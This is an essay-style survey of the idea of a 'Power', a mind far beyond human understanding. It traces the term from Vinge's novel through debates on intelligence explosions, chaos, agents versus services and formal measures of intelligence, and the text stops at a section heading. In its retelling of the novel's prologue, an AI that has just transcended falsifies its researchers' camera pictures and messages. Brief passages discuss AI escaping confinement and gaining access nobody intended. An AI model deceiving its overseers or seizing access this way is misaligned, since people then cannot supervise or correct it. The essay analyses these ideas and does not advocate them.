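# "Powers": superintelligent agents and whether an AI can be known to exceed human intelligence

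## What a "Power" is and where the idea comes from

A Power is an agent so far above human intelligence that people cannot follow or anticipate its reasoning. The term comes from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a 1992 novel by Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University. In the 1990s, a few people who wrote about the future of artificial intelligence borrowed it for AIs that might one day exist. The questions here are whether an AI could exceed human intelligence by as much as a Power does in the novel, and whether people would know if one did.

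"Power" is an old, informal term. The usual term now is "superintelligence", which covers a wider range of systems, including some whose thinking people might still be able to follow.

### Powers in Vinge's novel

Vinge's galaxy has four regions, the Zones of Thought, and the laws of physics in each limit how intelligent anything there can be. Clute (2020) describes them in an introduction to the novel. The Unthinking Depths surround the galactic centre, and almost nothing can think there. The next region is the Slow Zone, where humans evolved and where conscious machines are very unlikely. In the Beyond, machines can be conscious and ships can travel faster than light, and millions of species live there. The Transcend is the outermost region and the home of the Powers, who are gods or beings that others easily mistake for gods. Whole civilisations from the upper Beyond sometimes "transcend"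 and stop taking part in the affairs of those below them.

The Zones are a plot device with no real-world counterpart. Vinge expected machines to surpass people soon, and he could not describe a world run by such machines. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the novel's prequel, explains the Zones as his way of keeping that event from making stories impossible. He had used them before the novel in "The Blabber", a 1988 novelette.

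In the prologue of Vinge (1992), human researchers dig up a data archive that has lain under an airless planet for perhaps five billion years. They try to be careful by bringing their own computers and delaying any link to the wider network. Following recipes in the archive, they build a local network and add hardware to it, until the network "had transcended -- almost without the humans realizing". Some of the researchers suspect danger and load their children onto a freighter under cover of routine preparations. The new Power knows about the scheme but tolerates it because the humans are still of some use. Meanwhile, it falsifies their camera pictures and their messages from home. The halt in supply flights, which the researchers took for a safety measure, was also a ruse suggested in the archive.

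The researchers are neither stupid nor reckless, but almost everything they can observe reaches them through machines that the Power controls. Vinge's Power is also fallible. It notices very late that one of the fleeing ships carries a container from the archive, which may hold something poisonous to it, and then finds blind spots in itself that someone planted long before. A ship escapes. In the novel, at least, a mind far beyond human understanding can still be ignorant of things that matter to it.

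### From fiction into argument

Vinge had argued the underlying point outside fiction since a 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine. He gave the fullest statement of it ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought superhuman intelligence might come through AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He called the event the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the future stop working because the minds that drive progress are no longer human.

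He built on the work of the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge never calls such a being a Power in the 1993 paper, but he distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in quality, which he admits is hard to describe. To illustrate it, he asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog thoughts. A weakly superhuman mind would think too fast for people to keep up, but a patient person could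 go through a record of its thoughts and understand each one. Only the strongly superhuman kind resembles the Powers of the novel. The dog comparison assumes the point in question, that a mind could exceed ours in the way ours exceeds a dog's. Vinge also expected the arrival of superhuman intelligence to be a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", much as it is in the novel's prologue.

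The word "Power" was in use by December 1996, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used it in an argument on a mailing list. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he was answering a correspondent who thought that intelligence might level off at some universal point. He first defined smartness as the measure of what a mind sees as obvious, what it can see as obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. On his account, a mind takes in some ideas whole, which he called "semantic primitives", and builds larger structures out of them. What it can comprehend depends on how the primitives can fit together, and what it can invent depends on how well it can manipulate the structures.

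Yudkowsky compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the gap between P and NP in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. A hard sudoku, for example, may take an afternoon to solve but only a minute to check. If the comparison is right, people can comprehend a great deal that they could never have invented. An AI might then surpass every human inventor and still produce only results that people can follow once they see them. Such an AI would be superhuman but not a Power, because a Power's reasoning must be beyond human comprehension.

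Yudkowsky proposed that a mind could become a Power through a "Perceptual Transcend", after which everything it could formerly comprehend is obvious in retrospect and everything it could formerly invent is obvious. The structures of the old mind become the basic units of the new one. Something like this happens on a small scale when a child who once spelled out letters starts to see whole words. Yudkowsky's own example is a mind that perceives all of human knowledge in a single flash, as people perceive a picture. He thought that enough computing power would cause this change, and that a Power could then build new thoughts out of the larger units. Human brains could only simulate those units "through billions of years of labor".

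He had no experiment or working design to support this, and he said the idea of Perceptual Transcends had taken him maybe thirty seconds. He left open whether a qualitatively new kind of thought would appear. The post describes a mechanism that could produce a Power but gives no strong reason to think it works.

### The 1998 debate over understanding

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records their comments. In the open discussion that followed, Vinge reduced his position to two claims (*Singularity: Vinge responds*, 1998). He said that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is much weaker than claiming that nobody could understand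 any of that progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, discussed the popular analogy that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects (*15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, 1998). He argued that even if the analogy held, people might predict some posthuman behaviour, as ants predict some human behaviour.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied at length to several of the commentators, including Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would soon lead to anything drastically superhuman. In passing, he withdrew his 1996 assertion that Powers would be ethical and described the Zones of Thought as an ad hoc story device, "not plausible" as physics. His main contribution was an account of why people would fail to understand superhuman minds, based on what he called the complexity barrier and the simplicity barrier.

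Yudkowsky's complexity barrier was his answer to Damien Sullivan, who had pointed out that human brains are general-purpose computers. With a pencil and unlimited paper and time, a person could carry out any computation a machine can, so Sullivan held that nothing computable is beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky asked him to consider a program whose output no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10^18) internal states can produce. A person could work through it step by step but never grasp its behaviour as a whole, because the brain has only about 10^14 synapses (connections between nerve cells).

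The number of states can't be compared directly with the number of synapses, because sixty on-off switches already have more than 10^18 joint states. The argument is stronger in terms of storage. If no smaller machine will do, then nobody can compress the program very far, and a full description of it takes more than 10^18 bits. A brain that stored ten bits at every synapse would hold 10^15 bits.

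Even so, people seldom understand a thing by storing all of it. Engineers understand a processor with billions of transistors through a few layers of description, without picturing every part. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and suggested that a short program might have so many interacting properties at so many levels that people could not hold even the high-level description in mind. He may be right, but this is a conjecture about human cognition, and he had no measurement of where the limit lies.

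The simplicity barrier concerns the assumptions behind forecasts. People forecast by imagining changes to the present and taking the rest for granted. Yudkowsky argued that most of what they take for granted comes from evolution, large-scale physics and the interactions of competing agents, and that a superintelligence able to rebuild things from scratch might do away with all of these. Forecasts that rest on them would then fail together. He concluded that people of present-day intelligence would never understand the inner workings of such minds. Yet he allowed that their outward behaviour might obey a few simple rules that anyone could understand, and said that he might even bet on it.

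### How far above people

The early texts rank Powers relative to other agents but don't specify how much more intelligent than a person an agent must be to count as one. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a statement of belief for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about, lists points on which they might differ. One is whether the chain of enhancement stops at "superintelligences or Powers or somewhere beyond". This ordering puts Powers above superintelligences and allows for something beyond Powers.

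*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a "Power" in its glossary under "superintelligence", though the term has no entry of its own. Yudkowsky repeats a scale whose author he could not recall. On that scale, a "transhuman" mind has three or four times the computing capacity of a human, a superintelligence has a hundred or a thousand times, and a Power has billions or trillions of times the computing capacity of the Earth's whole population. About six billion people were alive in 2001, so a Power would have at least the capacity of about 6 × 10^18 human brains.

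Such figures are definite, but they measure only hardware. Two systems with equal computing power can differ enormously in what they accomplish, and a vast machine with a poor program may accomplish nothing. Yudkowsky observed that even a transhuman would be smarter than people and "thus fundamentally incomprehensible". If so, the higher levels are not needed to describe an agent that people cannot understand. The original question depends on whether people can understand the agent, and computing capacity does not settle that.

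### Agents, intelligence and superintelligence

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, rather than only answering or computing. In the same glossary, Yudkowsky describes such a mind as having an image of the world as it is and an image of the world as it should be, and choosing the actions it predicts will lead from the first to the second. He adds that an outside observer can recognise goal-oriented behaviour when a system starts from many different situations and acts differently in each to steer the world into the same narrow set of outcomes. A thermostat does this in a very small way.

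The most useful definition of intelligence here is an agent's ability to reach its goals in many different settings. It applies whether or not the agent is conscious or its goals are good. An observer can see whether an agent reaches its goals, whereas Yudkowsky's 1996 notion of smartness depends on what a mind finds obvious, which an observer can't see.

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The comparison is with the best people in each domain. The definition does not specify how large the excess is or whether people could follow the intellect's reasoning. A Power in Vinge's sense is therefore a superintelligence, but a system that outdid the best physicists, lawyers and generals at their own work, and could explain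 itself to them afterwards, could still fall well short of being a Power. A superintelligence also need not be an agent, since an intellect could greatly exceed people's without pursuing any goals.

A human-level general AI can do roughly what people can do across the range of their intellectual work, whereas a Power would far exceed them across that range. The label "human-level" is imprecise, because a machine with every human ability would also have a machine's speed and exact memory. Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that such a machine would therefore already be well past human level. A program that is superhuman at one game is too narrow to be a Power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not pursue any goal outside chess.

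A system that only answers questions might have more knowledge than any person and give answers no one can understand, but it doesn't pursue goals in the world, and people decide what to do with its answers. It becomes more like an agent if people start carrying out its answers without examining them, or connect it to software that carries them out.

### Possibility, knowledge and control

People who warn of a Power, or dismiss the idea, are usually taking a position on three claims at once. The first is that such an agent is possible, meaning that some physical system could be so much more intelligent than humans that people could not follow it. The second is that its superiority could be known. This requires some way to certify, or establish to a stated standard, that a particular system is, or is not, above a given level of ability. The third is that its superiority would matter for control,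 because there would be things its overseers (the people, institutions or weaker AIs that judge and constrain it) could no longer do.

Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Powers might be possible but appear only somewhat better than the best experts on every test people can devise. Overseers might be certain that a system outclasses them, yet that knowledge might not help them judge its proposals. And control may fail well before anything like a Power exists. When Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement would not work, he imagined a prisoner with a mind of ordinary human quality that thought a million times faster than its keepers.

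## Whether an AI could be a far more capable agent than any human

The case that an AI could be a Power, or something close to one, rests on four premises:

1. Human intelligence is not a ceiling, and a far more capable mind is physically possible.
2. People, or machines that people build, can reach that higher level.
3. More intelligence brings more ability to change the world.
4. The system would be an agent that pursues goals, and not only a tool that people consult.

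Most critics accept a modest version of each of these and reject an extreme one, so it matters which version an argument supports.

### Human intelligence is not a ceiling

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three forms a superhuman mind could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people do work that other animals can't. Vinge's weak superhumanity is a case of speed superintelligence, and his strong superhumanity is a case of quality superintelligence.

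*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, compares the three forms using the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Collective superintelligence does best at work that can be divided into parts. Quality is harder to reason about, because it isn't obvious what ten times the quality would mean. Bostrom thinks a mind of any one form could eventually build the other two, so all three could reach the same results.

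Machines have large physical advantages over brains. By Bostrom's figures, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A computer can also be much larger than a brain. People can copy a program, edit it without damaging the original, and in some designs move memories from one copy to another. The brain is therefore far from the physical limits on thinking machinery, although these advantages don't make a machine intelligent, as the early attempts to rank Powers by computing capacity showed.

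The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers don't face. It uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that it stopped growing when the advantage of extra neurons no longer outweighed the disadvantage of needing more food. That balance depended on how much food our ancestors could find and has nothing to do with how intelligent a mind can be. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues more generally that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound on intelligence.

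In 1998, Max More doubted that superhuman intelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI, though he did not dispute that it was possible. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. He saw no reason why an AI of the same ability should do better, and thought that large improvements might take decades or even centuries.

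In his reply, Yudkowsky put the objection more strongly than More had. Nearly all people have about the same level of intelligence. This could be a coincidence, or there could be a bottleneck that any mind would reach, in which case AIs might stop at "the same place as all the other sentients".

Yudkowsky answered that people have never redesigned their own brains. Genes direct the wiring of the brain, a process far less intelligent than the person it produces, so its limits tell us little about those of a mind that can rewrite itself. An AI with human programming skill could work on its own program, so he expected AIs to get stuck earlier, before they understood how their own programs were organised. His precedent was EURISKO, an early AI program that could improve its own rules but could not program itself to work in new fields. He thought an AI that got past this point would go through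 the human level without stopping. It would combine human judgement with machine search, like a Kasparov who could use Deep Blue's search to examine a million moves in a fraction of a second.

He conceded that More could be right. A shortage of computing power might keep an AI near human level for some years, though he guessed no more than ten.

Results since then are hard to reconcile with a universal bottleneck that stops every mind at about the level where human minds happen to be. Chess and Go programs passed the best human players and kept improving, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. These fields are only part of human intellectual work.

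### Deutsch's objection that people are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, denies that a quality superintelligence is possible. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AI can think, given enough time and memory, and that technology can supply both.

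Deutsch had already argued in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans can explain anything that any being can explain. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the main passages. The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if humans lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He regards the claim that they lack something else as equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural, because it implies that humans could never understand part of the world.

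Damien Sullivan took the same step about universal computers in 1998, and it is correct in theory. But a truly universal computer has unlimited memory, which no brain or machine has. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a 2025 blog post, objects that two universal computers can still differ enormously in what they accomplish. Speed alone can make the difference huge. A person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 32 billion years to repeat what a machine doing 10^18 operations a second does in one second.

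A separate objection, from a commenter in the online discussion, is that someone can carry out the steps of a computation without understanding it. A five-year-old could learn to manipulate the symbols of the logic that computers run on and have no idea what the purpose was. Another commenter defends Deutsch by pointing out that he treats explaining as more than computing. That is a fair reading, but it weakens his argument, because the theorem about universal computers is then no longer evidence that people are universal explainers.

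Deutsch can still say that technology will improve people as much as it improves AIs. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast about people who seem unable to learn hard subjects, he answered that a limitation shared by so many must be in their software, meaning roughly the ideas they have acquired, and not in their brains. If he is right, nobody is permanently unable to learn these subjects. But an overseer who would need ten years to acquire the ideas behind an AI's plan can't follow it this week, and a person with greatly increased memory and speed would be a very different overseer from any who exists now.

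Deutsch's account of human origins gives some support to the first premise. He holds that our ancestors' brains evolved to preserve and copy cultural knowledge. There was almost no innovation for hundreds of thousands of years, so evolution could hardly have selected for it. If so, the brain never evolved for original research, and there is no reason to think people are close to the best possible at it. His objection, if it works, rules out an AI with thoughts that people could never reach in principle, but not one that is far more capable than they are in practice.

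### Whether the higher level can be reached

The best-known route to an AI far more capable than people is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which an ultraintelligent machine designs a better one and the process repeats. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument starts from a machine that already far surpasses every person, so it does not show that people could build the first one. It also assumes that each machine improves on the last by enough to keep the process going.

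Chalmers set the argument out in steps so that critics could say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades after AI+. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, prevents the systems from using their abilities.

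He gives two main reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do the same in less time. The step to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that produces more intelligent systems when people improve it. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, while having children is not, because doing it better does not produce geniuses.

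The step to AI++ depends on the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the result is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the process can run forever without raising intelligence more than about 21% above the starting point. Both sequences begin with a 10% gain, so an observer who saw only the first step could not tell them apart.

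Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares the question to a nuclear reaction, which sustains itself if each neutron leads on average to at least one more and otherwise dies out. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, enough to double the neutrons every two minutes. He admits nobody knows the corresponding number for AI. As evidence that it might be high, he points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If improvements in intelligence became exponentially harder to find, the later step should have taken far longer. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it concerns a search by evolution, not by engineers.

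The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), argues that nobody has justified expecting the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to Turing designing a computer and the average person designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design what he did.

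Thorstad expects research to become harder as it goes on. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s fewer than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold, and they made up for it with more people and money. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Chip factories and power supplies take time to build, and physical laws restrict how small and how fast components can be.

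He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear growth in Elo rating, an estimate of playing strength based on game results. The Elo evidence is weaker than it looks, because equal steps in rating multiply the odds of winning. When a player's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating an unchanged opponent rise exponentially. Chalmers had warned that his own argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

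Supporters of explosive growth reply that even if ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers can grow faster than the difficulty does, because people can copy AI researchers. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, discusses such a model by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Using an estimate of how fast research productivity has declined, they still find accelerating growth under a range of assumptions. The essay argues that this result requires "a few mammoth assumptions", including one about how far more ideas can make up for diminishing returns to other inputs.

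The premise concerns how capable an AI could become, though the rate of growth matters a great deal for how much warning people would get. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and he does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. Even if improvements came slowly, through decades of ordinary engineering by people and machines together, an AI could still end up far more capable than any human. His argument counts against that outcome only if diminishing returns set in early enough to stop progress altogether. Nobody has shown that they would, or that progress would continue as far as Chalmers's AI++, which must exceed the best human by as much as a person exceeds a mouse.

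### From intelligence to power over the world

Chalmers noted that an explosion in one ability might not extend to others. For example, an AI that became steadily better at programming might not become better at diplomacy or war. He left the question open, and several critics have given reasons why intelligence might bring less power than people expect.

Chaos is one reason an AI might not be far more capable than humans at some tasks. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that nobody can predict its exact state for long. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to show that the room for improvement over humans depends on the task. Nearly everyone plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no mind could do better. In chess, computers have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, chaos would prevent even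 a superintelligence from planning the ball's path beyond a few bounces.

Weather forecasting shows how strict the limit is. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every day, that the first thermometer reading is wrong by a thousandth of a degree, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches one degree. Ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand, so the forecast lasts ten days. With instruments a million times more accurate, it would last only twenty days longer, because twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million. To forecast a whole year, the instruments would have to be about 10^107 times more accurate than the original thermometer. In the real atmosphere, better instruments would help even less, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large weather systems.

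This arithmetic rules out one kind of story about superintelligence. In a version that AI Impacts describes, an AI makes a remark that changes the listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, and a long chain of consequences ends with factories that serve the AI. Such a chain would pass through something chaotic at several points. Human brains may be chaotic too, with errors that grow in less than a second. If so, even a perfect scan of someone's brain would not reveal exactly what they will do next week.

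But an agent can often get what it wants without a long forecast. If it can observe the system and correct its course every day, a one-day forecast may be enough, however long the project lasts. Someone planning a June garden party in January can't predict the weather but can hire a tent. AI Impacts makes a similar point about pinball, where a better player could react faster or keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Con artists succeed without predicting anyone's exact words. Chaos also limits any people opposing the agent, so it caps how skilled either side can be without making them equal.

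The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman raise a related objection. As AI Impacts summarises it, intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term goals, because those depend on rules of thumb. They cite evidence from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that an AI running a company might have no advantage over a human chief executive who has AI advisers for the shorter tasks.

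The Swedish figures are weak support for such a broad conclusion. Voters and company boards look for charm, reputation and stamina as well as intelligence, and AI Impacts notes that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would explain the data equally well. The figures also cover only the human range, so they can't show what a mind far outside it would do with a ten-year plan. Most of such a plan would consist of short tasks anyway. AI Impacts accepts that the AI's advantage may be smaller than people assume, but doubts that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

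In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans can alter the climate and ancient humans could not, although their brains are much the same. The difference lies in knowledge, tools and institutions. On this view, an AI can be extremely capable and have little power if people decide what it has access to and adopt it slowly where mistakes would do serious harm. Max More similarly argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others to change the world, and would have to work at their pace.

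Capability alone does not make an agent powerful, since a brilliant prisoner in a locked cell has little power, but it is one of the main ways of getting power. A very useful system earns money, and its owners give it more access to make it more useful. A system that is good at finding software flaws or persuading people may also gain access that nobody meant to give it. Human thinking produced the tools and institutions that made modern humans powerful, and a mind that was better at such thinking might build its own. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can keep capability and power apart for a time. Whether people can do this with a mind far above their own depends on how well they can supervise it, which is disputed.

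### A single agent or many services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superintelligence might arrive without a superintelligent agent. He pictured a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services. AI could then improve AI, as Good expected, without any single system rewriting itself and pursuing its own goals. Together the services could exceed people at every kind of work without any of them being a Power.

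The usual reply is that agents are more useful. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts for itself will outperform one that only advises, because it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. It should also become more intelligent, since it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Companies would then buy agents even if advisory tools were safer.

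Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the strongest recent case that an AI could be a far more capable agent than any human in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering, which means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. They define a superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every problem of either kind where there is room to improve on human performance. This last condition excludes tic-tac-toe, which humans can already play perfectly, and answers most of the objection that chaos limits what any mind can predict.

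*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book, defends this kind of definition with a comparison to engines. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because they turn other forms of energy into motion. By the same reasoning, anything that predicts and steers is intelligent, whatever it is made of.

If intelligence includes steering, then a superintelligence is an agent by definition, and a system that only predicted would not qualify. This definition doesn't show that anyone will build a superintelligent agent, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue from how AIs are trained. When developers reward a system for completing long and difficult tasks, they favour systems that keep working towards an outcome despite obstacles, and that persistence is most of what it means to have a goal.

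AI deployment in 2026 supports the case for agents on some points and the case for services on others. The leading companies sold general models that work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the model makes a plan, writes and runs code, looks things up and corrects its mistakes. It often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Drexler expected specialised services, but a single model now writes software, drafts contracts and analyses biological data. Gwern's prediction that buyers would prefer systems that act has held up well.

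Other features look more like Drexler's picture. Most of these agents receive a limited task from a person and stop when they finish it. Companies also run them in large groups, such as the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI set to work on one problem about fluid flow. Such a group resembles a collection of services more than a single mind, although every member is an agent and all work towards one goal. If the group plans, divides up the work and checks the results without human help, an outside observer may as well treat it as one agent. We cannot tell from the deployments of 2026 whether a far more capable system would form lasting goals of its own.

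Some critics accept that there will be superintelligent agents but reject the usual description of their goals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review essay on Bostrom's book, agrees that human brains are nowhere near the maximum that physics allows. But he objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the dangers of one design, a system that maximises a fixed reward, as dangers of AI in general. Deutsch goes further, arguing that a true general intelligence chooses its own goals and might decide in the middle of a chess game to play for the most interesting position instead of a win. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he still regards choosing motivations as the mark of general intelligence. Both views matter for whether such a mind would be dangerous, but neither gives a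 reason to doubt that it would be an agent, because a system that revises its goals still acts on the goals it has.

### Which premises have strong support

The evidence is strongest for the premise that intelligence can exceed the human level. Human intelligence is far below the physical limits, evolution worked under constraints that no longer apply, and machines have already passed the best humans in several demanding fields. It is still disputed whether a higher mind could have thoughts that people could never follow, or only thoughts that they could follow with far more time and memory than they have. An AI would need only the second kind to be a Power in practice.

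It is less certain, but still likely, that people and their machines can reach a level well above the best humans, since this requires only that progress continue. Good's rapid intelligence explosion and a lead as large as Chalmers's AI++ are much more doubtful, because both depend on returns to intelligence that nobody has measured.

The premise about changing the world is sound if it means that greater intelligence usually helps, but it is contested whether intelligence alone would be enough to overcome people who control the money, the machines and the law. Developers already sell capable agents, so a superintelligent system could certainly be an agent. It is still open whether it would be a single agent with lasting goals or many agents that each do a job and stop.

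## What it means for one mind to be more intelligent than another

An AI could exceed people in at least three senses. It could dominate them, by being at least as good in every domain and better in some. It could be better on a weighted average, so that a large lead in some domains makes up for weakness in others. Or it could beat them when they compete. An adult exceeds a small child in nearly all these senses, so which sense we use seldom matters in ordinary life, but it does matter for AI systems, whose abilities are far more uneven.

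Averages depend on the weights. Suppose three agents do two kinds of task, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Agent | First kind | Second kind | Average if the first kind counts double | Average if the second kind counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

A ranks above B when the first kind of task has more than three sevenths of the weight, and below B when it has less. The agents are the same in both columns. C dominates the other two, so it ranks first under any weighting.

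Contests may also fail to produce a ranking. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors, who beats one who always chooses paper, who beats the rock player.

### An average over every possible environment

The best-known attempt to define intelligence mathematically is an average. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, express the ability to reach goals in many different settings as a formula:

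Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π (pi) is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment. It is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. The total can never exceed 1.
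- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which the authors call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.
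- Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer program can describe. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their example environments is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

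The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial can fit the same four numbers and continue with 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Agents that prefer simple explanations score well on Υ because simple environments have most of the weight.

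An intelligent choice can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player keeps a note by answering yes. After twelve rounds any intelligent player would say yes again, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The formula therefore averages over many environments.

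Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. The rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so chess has little weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights each one by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating Υ by testing agents on randomly generated environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how to build such a test.

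A high Υ score would not show that an agent is good at anything people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Even AIXI would drive terribly at first because it starts with no knowledge of the Earth, while Google's car system would drive well but do badly in environments unrelated to driving. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from the eyes, ears and other senses, so they thought some learning programs might score almost as well as people. A program could therefore have a higher Υ than any human without being a threat to anyone.

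### The choice of reference machine

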